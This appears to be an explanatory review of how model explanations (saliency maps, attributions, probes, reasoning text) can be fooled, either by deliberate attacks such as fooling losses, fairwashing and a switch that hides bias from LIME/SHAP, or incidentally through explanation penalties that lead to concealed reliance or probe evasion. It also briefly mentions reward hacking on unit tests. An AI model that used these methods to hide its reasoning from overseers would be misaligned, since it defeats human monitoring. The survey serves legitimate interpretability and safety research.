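# Deliberate attacks on model explanations and incidental training pressure: how far the two compare

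## Explanations as training signals, and what deliberate and incidental pressure mean

A neural network computes its outputs from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why it produced a given output. Explanation methods turn part of that computation into something a person can inspect, such as a score for each part of the input or a heat map over an image. Developers mostly use them after training, to check whether the reasons for a model's outputs are acceptable. Since about 2017, some researchers have also used them during training, penalizing a model when its explanation looks wrong.

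Between 2019 and 2020, several groups deliberately changed networks' explanations through training while barely changing their predictions. A developer who penalizes bad-looking explanations to improve a model may run nearly the same computation. It is unclear whether this also produces misleading explanations. The question matters in practice because developers now deliberately train models on signals based on their explanations, and have sometimes done so by accident.

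### A loan model that uses race

Suppose a bank trains a small neural network to score loan applications. Each application is a row of numbers (income, existing debt, postcode, and race, simplified to 0 or 1), and the network returns a single score. The bank trains the network on past loans using a loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the actual outcomes. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight in the network, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training takes many thousands of steps.

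If race helps to predict the outcomes in the bank's records, these steps will build race into the score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training procedure, which does not distinguish between two features that lower the loss by the same amount, even if a person would accept one and reject the other.

The developer now computes an attribution, which gives each part of an input a number for how much it mattered to the output. The simplest attribution is again a gradient, this time of the applicant's score with respect to the inputs. It measures how fast the score would change if the race entry changed a little. For this network the score would change fast, so the developer sees that race matters. Another attribution method replaces the applicant's race entry with another applicant's and records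 how much the score changes.

A large language model that reads application letters has no column for race, but the developer can train a probe on its activations, the numbers that the network's intermediate layers produce. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that predicts some property from the activations. The result shows whether the information is present, which is a weaker finding than whether the model uses it. Fel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a résumé screener, which may well represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. Attributions, probe scores and the reasoning text that some language models write before they answer are all interpretability signals, meaning information about how a model reaches its output that people use to judge the model.

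Having seen the problem, the developer adds a term to the loss:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ · ω(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and R is the original loss on the lending task. ω is a measure that grows as the explanation looks worse, such as the average squared attribution to race, and λ sets how heavily ω counts. The second term is an explanation penalty. Training resumes, and ω eventually falls close to zero.

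### Two ways to satisfy the penalty

The developer hopes that the network has stopped using race. In a linear model, an attribution of zero would show that it had. Fel and colleagues prove that, with a linear readout, each attribution measure they consider is zero exactly when the score does not depend on the feature, provided the feature varies in the data.

Because neural networks are not linear, there is a second way to bring the gradient attribution to zero. Let r be the race entry and let the score contain the term 3r² − 2r³. The slope of that term is 6r − 6r², which is zero at r = 0 and r = 1. Every applicant has one of those two values, so the gradient attribution to race is exactly zero for everyone in the bank's files. Yet moving r from 0 to 1 still raises the term from 0 to 1, as much as a plain linear term would. The model uses race as before but the explanation no longer shows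 it, which is called concealed reliance. Reliance is concealed only with respect to a particular explanation, and here the method that swaps race entries between applicants would reveal it.

A penalty on the race entry may push weight onto the postcode, which in many cities carries much of the same information. The attribution to race is then low and correct, because the network ignores that entry, but applicants of one race still get worse scores. Whether this counts as concealed reliance depends on what the developer cared about. The penalty worked if the concern was the race entry itself, but the developer seems more likely to have cared about the information, which the network still uses through the unpenalized postcode.

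Nearly every case inside a network resembles the postcode case, because a layer can store the same information along many different directions. Fel and colleagues show this in a two-layer linear network. They removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature and let training continue. The correlation between that feature and what the output layer reads rose from 0.02 to 0.61, because the information was still useful for the task and the encoder could store it along other directions. They call such outcomes "circumvention" and avoid the more common "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to hide something. Gradient descent has no such intent and only adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

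Training against a probe can change a model's behaviour or merely fool the probe, and both outcomes can occur in the same experimental set-up. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. They trained it to lower a harmfulness probe's score, computing the updates by differentiating through the probe. In one condition they kept the probe fixed. The activations soon crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model went on complying. In the other condition they kept adjusting the probe as the model changed, and harmful compliance fell substantially with little loss of general ability. The change in behaviour took an odd form. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained model offered a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.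 A freshly trained probe could still detect harmfulness from the activations afterwards. Both conditions had the same aim and the same access to the gradient, so the outcome depended on whether the probe was updated along with the model.

### Where the question comes from

Researchers warned about training on explanations when they first brought the idea into AI safety. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues (2018) noted that essentially all their techniques are differentiable, so a model can be trained through them. They hoped that human feedback on a model's decision process would help where feedback on outputs fails, for example when a bias is too subtle for an evaluator to notice in any single answer. In the same passage, they conceded that a model optimized to look right in an interface might fool the interface's users.

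In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger separates two uses of transparency tools. The first is to audit the finished model and, if it has learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. The second is to give the model feedback on its process during training, through a loss penalty or a reward, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Hubinger thought the second use could steer training away from bad models, but at the risk of producing one that only looks transparent. His *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a scheme in which people train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, then use transparency tools to check the result for deception. Such an audit applies no gradient, but it becomes a selection criterion if a developer discards every model that fails and keeps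 training new ones until one passes.

Such plans require tools that Hubinger, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), calls "robust-to-training", meaning that they keep giving correct answers even after someone trains directly on their output. His example is a model that, according to the tools, cares about gold coins. If someone adds a term to the loss that rewards the reading "does not care about gold coins", a robust tool should never give that reading for a model that still cares about them. He judged that there had been essentially no progress towards such tools, and suggested that researchers begin by training on transparency metrics and watching what breaks.

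Hubinger also distinguished two adversaries a tool may have to withstand: gradient descent, and a deceptive model that understands the checks and plans around them. He guessed that gradient descent is easier to withstand, because it is a simple search by small local steps that people could in principle follow. But he acknowledged that gradient descent acts on the model's internals more directly than the model itself can, and that training usually has far more computing power behind it. None of the loan examples above requires a model that can plan.

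Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published the same year (2022), states the worry most bluntly. He argued that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

The outcome depends on the relative size of the two parts, which the argument does not specify. In an invented example, a bank has 100 equally accurate loan models, of which 80 visibly use race, 15 do not use it, and 5 use it but have clean attributions. Keeping only the models with clean attributions leaves 20, of which 5 conceal their use of race. The share of concealers rises from 5 to 25 per cent, while the share of models that use race at all falls from 85 to 25 per cent. Yudkowsky is right in this example that selection makes concealment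 more common, but the bank is still better off unless it now trusts the attribution completely. If the 20 models with clean attributions were instead 2 honest models and 18 concealers, the result would look much worse. Gradient training, unlike selection from a fixed set, can also create concealing models that were not among the original 100. The result of Libon and colleagues suggests that the proportion of concealers also depends on the detector, and they present it as evidence against a blanket ban on training with interpretability signals.

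### An attacker in the room

Attacks on attribution methods seem to be direct evidence for the pessimistic side. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on these attacks and the defences against them. Some attacks alter the input, and others alter the model, as Heo and colleagues did with image classifiers in 2019.

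One attack in the survey, by Slack and colleagues (2020), bears closely on the bank because they tested it on credit data, among other datasets. It targets LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods that query a model on artificially altered copies of an input. These copies look unlike real applications, so the attacker trains a detector to tell the two apart. The biased model then decides the real cases and a harmless substitute answers the artificial ones, which makes the explanations look fair while the decisions stay biased. Slack and colleagues designed this switch deliberately, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce it by chance, so the attack provides little evidence about what a good-faith penalty would do.

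When an attack works by retraining, however, an attacker and an honest developer could use the same penalty. If they also used the same λ, data and starting weights, they would get the same model up to random variation, because intent is not a term in the loss. Intent affects the model only through choices about which penalty to write, how heavily to weight it, when to stop training, and whether to check the result with a second explanation method. An attacker adjusts these choices until the explanation misleads. The attack papers therefore show that misleading solutions exist and that an optimizer can reach them when someone steers towards them. How often training reaches them without steering is a separate empirical question.

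Deliberate manipulation is training or selection meant to make an explanation misleading. Incidental pressure is training or selection that favours better-looking explanations, although nobody wants them to mislead. Incidental pressure comes in four kinds.

The bank's developer has already given one example, the honest penalty. Someone openly adds a term to the loss, hoping that the model will change along with its explanation.

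A leak is less visible. It happens when a mistake lets the signal into training against the developer's intent. For example, a programming error might pass a language model's reasoning text to a grader that should receive only the final answer, so the model is rewarded for reasoning that raises the grader's score. Anthropic has reported incidents of this type.

Model selection involves no training on the signal. The bank trains twenty networks, finds them equally accurate, and deploys the one with the lowest attribution to race. Such a choice is usually available because, as Fel and colleagues note, a task generally has many solutions that perform equally well but rely on different things. For example, a coding model that solves its benchmark may earn the same reward as one that reads the answers off the unit tests.

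Finally, spillover can arise when developers train on outputs alone. The same weights produce a model's answers, reasoning text and activations, so pressure on the answers can alter the other two. Rewarding answers that look harmless may also teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Fel and colleagues list outcome-based reinforcement learning as an existing threat to monitoring because it gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning legible. They also mention developers who adjust rewards after spotting bad behaviour, which falls somewhere between spillover and selection.

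These kinds of pressure differ from the attacks, and from one another, in three technical respects. The first is gradient access, meaning whether the weight update comes from differentiating through the explanation itself. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found with a small language model that a toxicity probe stayed usable after preference-based training, while a penalty on the probe score led to partial evasion. The second is whether the signal is differentiable. An attribution changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient even if the training method doesn't use it, whereas a person's yes-or-no verdict on a page of reasoning has none. The third is training time. Circumvention builds up gradually, and Fel and colleagues warn that an intervention that is harmless over a short run may defeat its own monitor over a longer one.

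## An attack with full gradient access: the saliency-map experiments of Heo and colleagues (2019)

For an image classifier, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a heat map over the picture marking the pixels that mattered most to the output. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained well-known classifiers so that their saliency maps became misleading while their accuracy barely changed. They had full gradient access, since they computed each weight update by differentiating through the map itself. In their motivating example, which is close to the bank's, a developer discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race and, instead of repairing it, retrains it until a regulator's explanation tool no longer shows the problem.

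### Four fooling losses

The attack starts from a trained network with weights w₀ and continues training on a new loss:

L(w) = L_C(w) + λ · L_F(w, w₀)

L_C is the ordinary classification loss and L_F is a fooling loss computed from the saliency maps. The combined loss has the same form as the bank's loss, with the fooling loss in place of the explanation penalty.

Heo and colleagues attacked three saliency-map methods. SimpleGrad is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid of detected features. It weights each feature by the gradient of the class score and sums the results. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the inputs that contributed to it. Grad-CAM needs a backward pass through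 the network, which the attack treats as one more step of the forward computation before differentiating through the whole chain.

The Location loss is the squared difference between the map and a fixed template, which is 1 in a frame around the edge of the image and 0 in the middle. Lowering it moves the apparent importance to the border, whatever the picture contains. The Top-k loss penalizes the absolute attribution to the pixels that ranked in the top k per cent of the original model's map. The Center-mass loss falls as the map's centre of mass moves away from its original position. The Active loss uses composite images that contain both an African elephant and a firetruck. It pushes the map for "elephant" towards the original map for "firetruck" and vice versa.

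Heo and colleagues call the first three "passive fooling", meaning that the map becomes uninformative, and the last "active fooling", meaning that it points at a specific wrong object. In both cases someone deliberately trains the model to produce misleading maps, although the word "passive" can suggest that the effect is incidental.

The Top-k loss is still very close to the explanation penalty an honest developer would use. Both lower the attribution to a chosen set of inputs, and their formulas differ only in that the Top-k loss uses absolute values instead of squares. The attacker Top-k describes chooses the inputs that the model uses most, while an honest developer chooses inputs that the model should not need.

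The resemblance is even closer in a small demonstration on census income data. An LRP map of the original network gave high importance to race and sex. Heo and colleagues retrained the network with a Location template that was zero at those two features. Accuracy stayed essentially the same, and the new map attributed little to either feature. They describe the bias as disguised, which may well be right, but steady accuracy alone does not establish it, because a network that had stopped using race and sex might score just as well by using the remaining columns. To distinguish the two possibilities, one needs a test of reliance that does not depend on the penalized map. Heo and colleagues ran such a test on one of their image classifiers.

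### Success rates and accuracy

The main experiments used three networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG19 is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet50 and DenseNet121 also have connections that skip layers. Heo and colleagues measured success as the share of images on which the new map met a threshold. For instance, a Center-mass attack succeeded if it moved the centre of mass by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. They chose the thresholds by eye, comparing the maps with the value of the loss during training, so the percentages depend partly on their judgement of what looks fooled. They evaluated the passive attacks on 10,000 validation images and the active ones on 200 composites.

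Each cell below gives the success rate on the type of map that the attack penalized, with the network's top-1 accuracy after the attack in brackets. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct. The active attacks have two success rates, one for the elephant and one for the firetruck. The LRP maps come from a late layer, where Heo and colleagues found them easier to manipulate than at the pixels.

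| Loss and penalized map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | (72.4) | (76.1) | (74.4) |
| Location, LRP | 87.5 (71.8) | 83.2 (73.0) | 26.6 (72.5) |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 (71.5) | 97.3 (74.2) | 81.8 (73.7) |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 (71.6) | 61.5 (73.7) | 53.8 (72.3) |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 (72.1) | 99.9 (74.7) | 98.3 (73.1) |
| Center-mass, LRP | 99.9 (70.4) | 63.3 (73.4) | 51.9 (72.8) |
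| Center-mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0 (70.6) | 67.3 (74.7) | 72.7 (72.4) |
| Active, LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 (71.3) | 34.0 / 31.5 (74.7) | 0.0 / 0.0 (71.9) |
| Active, Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 (71.2) | 76.0 / 87.5 (75.9) | 4.0 / 0.0 (71.7) |

The clearest success is the Top-k attack on ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps. It worked on 99.9 per cent of images the network had not trained on and lowered top-1 accuracy from 76.1 to 74.7 per cent. The attack therefore changed how the network produces maps in general, not just for the training images.

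Swapping two objects was much harder than making a map uninformative. On VGG19, the swap worked for about 95 per cent of images when the loss used LRP. When the loss used Grad-CAM, the swap worked for 70 per cent of the firetruck maps and 1 per cent of the elephant maps. On DenseNet121, it almost never worked. Heo and colleagues suspect that a strict threshold partly explains this, since some of DenseNet121's maps shifted visibly.

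The active attacks may have changed the models' predictions as well as the maps. Heo and colleagues checked accuracy on the two target classes, with 50 validation images each, and judged it similar to the original given the small sample. In the most successful attack, on VGG19 with LRP, accuracy on firetrucks fell from 94 to 78 per cent, while accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell by only 1.1 points. The firetruck drop amounts to only eight images, but it occurred in one of the two classes whose explanations the attack had altered.

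Checking a second explanation method often revealed the manipulation. The ResNet50 attack that fooled 99.9 per cent of Grad-CAM maps fooled only 5.3 per cent of LRP maps and 0.3 per cent of gradient maps. Attacks that penalized LRP usually affected the other methods more. The Location attack on ResNet50's LRP maps also fooled 42.1 per cent of its Grad-CAM maps and 81.1 per cent of its gradient maps. Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence against altered images that uses such differences between methods. Rieger and Hansen (2020) average the maps from several methods, and the average stays close to the original when an attack targets only one of them. The effect of the LRP attacks on other methods shows that averaging would give less protection when the methods share a weakness.

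Maps that average over many points were also harder to fool. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradient maps. Heo and colleagues applied the Location loss to VGG19's plain gradient map and examined the effect on the SmoothGrad map. By the time the SmoothGrad map looked convincingly fooled, the network had lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the first five guesses), compared with about 1 point in the other attacks.

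Other checks did not reveal the manipulation. Adding random noise to the weights reduced accuracy similarly in a fooled ResNet50 and the original, and it did not restore the fooled model's saliency maps. The Location attack also worked on a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to make it err.

### Removing pixels to check the model's reasons

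If a retrained network classified elephants by the border of the photograph, a saliency map that highlighted the border would be correct. Heo and colleagues therefore needed evidence that retraining had not changed the features the network used. They used a test that Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) had designed in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* to compare different kinds of saliency map on the same network.

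The test uses a map as a ranking of the image's regions. The tester replaces the top-ranked region with random values, then the next, and records the class score each time. If the network really relies on the top-ranked regions, its score should fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarizes the fall:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, …, L

Here s(x) is the score for the intact image and s(xₖ) is the score after k replacements. Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three replacements. The differences from the starting score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which average about 0.43. With a poor ranking, the score might go from 0.9 to 0.88, 0.85 and 0.5, for an average difference of about 0.12.

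Heo and colleagues applied the test to DenseNet121 before and after the Top-k attack on its Grad-CAM maps, averaging over 10,000 images. For both networks, they removed pixels in the order given by the original map, in the order given by the fooled map, and at random. With the original order, the two networks' scores fell almost identically. With the fooled order, both networks' scores fell more slowly than with random removal. The fooled network therefore still depended on the regions in the original map, and the fooled map was a worse guide to its behaviour than a random ordering of pixels.

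That is good evidence of concealed reliance, though it covers one of the 24 combinations of network, loss and map. The finding that the reasons did not change is less secure than the finding that the new map is wrong, because it depends on comparing AOPC between two networks. AOPC is more reliable within a single network, where the new map was compared with the old map and a random order.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use two linear models to show that AOPC scores can differ between models even when the attributions for both are correct. Each model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, and these weights are the correct attributions. If a tester removes the inputs from largest weight to smallest, the first model scores 0.75 and the second 0.90, only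 because the second relies more heavily on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues also tested language models and found that, on the same dataset, the highest AOPC any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

This weakens Heo and colleagues' result less than it weakens the eleven studies that Edin and colleagues criticize. Those studies compared how faithful different models' explanations were. Heo and colleagues compared how two closely related networks responded to the same removals, and nearly identical responses would be unlikely if the networks used different parts of the image. But the averages over 10,000 images could still match if the networks differed on individual images, or if the manipulated network used a new source of evidence alongside the old one.

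AOPC also measures behaviour on damaged images. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), it tests whether a map's ordering agrees with the model's behaviour under the corresponding perturbations. A photograph with patches of random values is unlike anything in ImageNet, and a network's response to such patches could be poor evidence of how it uses ordinary photographs. Slack and colleagues' switch exploits this difference between altered and ordinary inputs by sending altered loan applications to a harmless substitute model. Heo and colleagues did not train their networks to pass the pixel-removal test, so it remains informative here, but it would be weaker evidence about a network trained to pass it.

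### Freedom in the logits

Heo and colleagues use a sketch of two decision boundaries to explain why their attack works. Both boundaries separate the same data points almost equally well, but they run between the points at different angles. Gradients depend on the boundary's angle, so two equally accurate models can have very different saliency maps. Later work made this intuition precise in several ways, the simplest of which concerns the last step of a classifier.

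A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels between the top and bottom. The probabilities stay the same for every input, and so does the training loss. But the gradient of each logit with respect to the input changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) prove this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and conclude that the gradient of a single logit may carry no information about how a model tells classes apart. This matters in practice because explanation tools usually work on the logits.

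A bank's network might have two logits. The "approve" logit is u − 2r, where u summarizes the applicant's finances and r is the race entry, and the "reject" logit is 0. The gradient of the "approve" logit with respect to race is −2, so the attribution shows that the network relies on race. Adding 2r to both logits changes "approve" to u and "reject" to 2r. The difference between them is still u − 2r, so every applicant's probability of approval is unchanged, but the attribution of "approve" to race is now zero.

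The race entry has only moved to the other logit, and an auditor who explained the difference between the two logits would find it immediately. This also didn't require any nonlinear trick inside the network's layers. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a comparable edit to a convolutional image classifier, which makes every logit depend strongly on one position in the final pooling layer. The softmax outputs do not change, so the edited network is at the same minimum of the training loss as the original.

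Explaining probabilities or the loss instead of logits rules out this way of changing the gradients, but not another. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency sine term, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. A function's values at a set of points constrain its slopes there very little unless something also keeps the function smooth.

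The softmax result also affects the pixel-removal test. If the tester tracks logits, adding g to them can change the curve without changing the classifier's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

### Freedom away from the data

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed the input image instead of the network's weights. They altered a photograph of a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, until its saliency map matched that of a cat photograph, while the network's output stayed nearly constant. The attack worked for six explanation methods and several architectures.

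Their analysis considers the surface formed by all images that give the network the same output. The gradient at any image is perpendicular to this surface. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there. They prove the following bound for h, the gradient map scaled to length 1:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |κ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here d is the distance between the images p and p₀ along the surface, κ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the weights. β measures how sharply the network's units bend. A standard unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so it has a kink at zero. Replacing ReLUs with a rounded version lowers β, which limits how fast the map can change.

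Dombrowski and colleagues defend against manipulation by computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network. They prove that, for a one-layer network, this smoothing gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many noise samples. This helps explain why the network lost accuracy when Heo and colleagues trained it to fool SmoothGrad. An optimizer can change the gradient's direction at a single point with little loss of accuracy, but changing the direction of its average over a neighbourhood requires changing the network's outputs across that neighbourhood.

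In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) make the most general argument about attacks on the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and realistic photographs fill only a tiny part of that space. Anders and colleagues assume that these photographs lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions, the data manifold. Training and test images all come from this surface, so they determine how the classifier's output changes along it but not how it changes in perpendicular directions.

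Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier that agrees with the first everywhere on the data manifold and has a gradient map close to the target. If the input has D dimensions and the manifold has d, the map's average squared error is at most d/D, on a scale where the largest possible error for one input is 1. If the manifold of photographs had 1,500 dimensions (an invented figure), the bound would be about 0.01.

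Their credit example shows the construction in three variables. A bank scores applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, so gender dominates. It then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 × income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times it to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. An attribution chart then shows huge bars for income and taxes and a barely visible one for gender.

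The gender weight is still 0.9. The manipulation makes gender look small in a chart of relative importance but does nothing to satisfy a penalty on gender's absolute attribution. No change of this kind could, because applicants' gender varies independently of the other inputs, so changing its weight would change the decisions. The weight could fall without changing any decision only if another input duplicated gender in the data, and the attribution would then move to that input, much as it moved to the postcode in the loan example. The theorem therefore gives a model less room to evade an honest penalty than its generality suggests. If a feature has only two values, a nonlinear network can also satisfy the penalty without changing its decisions, as the term 3r² − 2r³ showed in the loan example.

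For deep networks, Anders and colleagues could not write down the second classifier by hand, so they searched for it by gradient descent. Their loss had one term for matching the original outputs and another for matching a target map shaped like the number 42. On three small image datasets, the maps closely resembled the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single manipulated model produced misleading maps under three gradient-based methods.

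Anders and colleagues also propose repairing the maps by keeping only the part that lies along the data manifold. Two classifiers that agree on all realistic images must agree on that part. The repaired maps were considerably harder to fool, even when they trained a model directly against them. But the repair requires an estimate of the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small colour images of the CIFAR10 dataset.

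### Existence and reachability

The softmax argument and the theorem of Anders and colleagues show that misleading models exist, but not that a given training process will produce one. Training starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, and among models with equal loss it may be much more likely to reach some than others.

Adding the same number to every logit never changes the loss, so ordinary training doesn't push this shift toward any pattern. Yet *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that the shift reflects an image's contrast and sharpness. It attributes this to the inductive bias of training, which is its built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well.

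Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of ordinary networks usually highlight the object in the picture, given that logit gradients can be arbitrary. They suggest that each logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical the image is of its class, so its gradient follows the structure of real images. To test this, they trained networks to strengthen or weaken that property. Strengthening it produced maps that did better in a pixel-removal test based on accuracy, and weakening it produced maps that did worse. Why ordinary training produces the property remains an open question.

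Heo and colleagues trained one comparison network with a penalty on the size of its logit gradients. The penalty used no target map and was not meant to mislead anyone, though the optimizer had the same gradient access as in the attacks. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 76.6 per cent on a dataset of 100 classes, but the network's maps improved. They even identified the unimportant pixels for the unpenalized network better than that network's own maps did. Differentiating through an explanation therefore need not make the explanation worse. The result may not carry over to a penalty on race or on a patch of the image, because a penalty on overall gradient size does not single out a feature to hide.

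Heo and colleagues produced misleading networks with a short period of further training, but even their deliberate search sometimes failed. On DenseNet121, the swap almost never worked, even when they raised λ to 15, the highest value they used. The theorem of Anders and colleagues covers classifiers in general and does not guarantee that a DenseNet121 with swapped maps exists. Perhaps no such network exists at that accuracy, or perhaps one does and training could not find it.

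The successful attacks came under conditions that favoured concealment. Most importantly, the Top-k loss penalized attribution to the pixels the network needed. A network that lowered this loss by ignoring the elephant would have misclassified the photograph, so hiding the reliance was close to the only way to do well on both the Top-k loss and the classification loss. A developer who penalizes attribution in good faith usually targets a feature the task does not require, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. The network can then also satisfy the penalty by no longer using the feature.

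Heo and colleagues also set λ separately for each network, loss and type of map, at values from 0.25 to 15, and judged success by whether the maps looked manipulated as intended. An honest developer would tune λ too, but would probably look for good accuracy and a clean map. A network that no longer uses the unwanted feature can meet both criteria, but so can one that still uses it and hides it. Heo and colleagues also started with fully trained networks and used very small learning rates, between one ten-millionth and six millionths. Such small steps seem likely to preserve a network's existing way of recognizing objects, though they did not compare this with training from scratch. If a developer applies a penalty from the first training step, the network may never learn the unwanted feature.

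### Feature visualizations and circuits

Later researchers used the same kind of loss to attack tools that describe a network's internal parts. Feature visualization characterizes a unit by the images that activate it most, either photographs from the training set or synthetic images optimized to activate it. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, fine-tuned the image classifier AlexNet so that images near a few chosen photographs strongly activated every channel, or group of units, in a layer. Afterwards, almost all the synthetic images for the layer's channels showed the same pattern, and the top photographs had also changed. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point.

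Nanfack and colleagues attacked two AlexNet layers. In one, the channels still ranked photographs in roughly the same order as before, so the visualizations had changed much more than the channels' behaviour. In the other, the order changed so much that Nanfack and colleagues think the behaviour had probably changed too. Some of the new visualizations in that layer may therefore have been accurate pictures of altered channels.

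This attack had little effect on circuits, the small subnetworks that reproduce most of a channel's behaviour. Nanfack and colleagues found these circuits by scoring each connection's contribution and discarding the weak ones. In the circuit they examined, at least half of the most important channels they displayed in each earlier layer remained after the attack. When they pruned that circuit further, the false visualization disappeared and something like the original returned. They then wrote a second loss that directly lowered the rank of each circuit's most important connections. This changed the circuits while largely preserving the behaviour of the channels those circuits explained. The second attack was less effective when they targeted several circuits at once and tried to preserve accuracy.

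## A well-meant penalty: training models to be right for the right reasons (2017 onward)

Two years before the attack on saliency maps, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized a similar kind of map for the opposite purpose, to stop classifiers from relying on features that an expert had marked as irrelevant. One of their motivating cases was a hospital model that had learned to treat asthma as lowering the risk for pneumonia patients. The records did show this pattern, because asthmatics had received better care from the start.

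They justified the penalty by arguing that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. The attacks show that explanations can be made unfaithful deliberately. Several groups have since tested whether they can also become unfaithful when nobody intends it.

### The loss, term by term

Each training example comes with a mask, a row of zeros and ones as long as the input. An expert writes 1 at every position that should not matter for that example. Let xₙd be input d of example n, and Aₙd its mask entry. Let yₙₖ be 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and let ŷₙₖ be the predicted probability of class k. The loss is:

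L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term, "right answers", is the usual classification loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct class. The second, "right reasons", is the explanation penalty. It adds up the log probabilities of all classes and measures how fast the sum changes with each input. The mask removes the rates of change for inputs the expert did not mark, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of the rest. The third term keeps the weights θ small, which makes the network's function smoother. Later work found that the explanation penalty depends on this seemingly routine term.

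Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients on irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those on relevant ones. A relevant input can rightly have a small gradient when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

Because the penalty uses log probabilities, adding the same function to every logit cannot lower it. With two classes, the summed term equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the difference between the logits, where p is the probability of one class. The penalty is therefore close to full strength on confident predictions and zero at the decision boundary, where p is one half.

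Developers usually choose a constant such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data. That can fail here because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. An error of a factor of ten made little difference, but much larger values outweighed the classification loss, and the network then predicted no better than chance.

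### Three datasets with a built-in shortcut

Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST by adding a grey square of four by four pixels to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 3 had a shade of 180 and a 7 had a shade of 80. In the test images, the shade was random. A small network trained without the penalty reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images and 55 per cent on the test images. With the penalty on and masks covering the squares, test accuracy returned to roughly 96 per cent, the same network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

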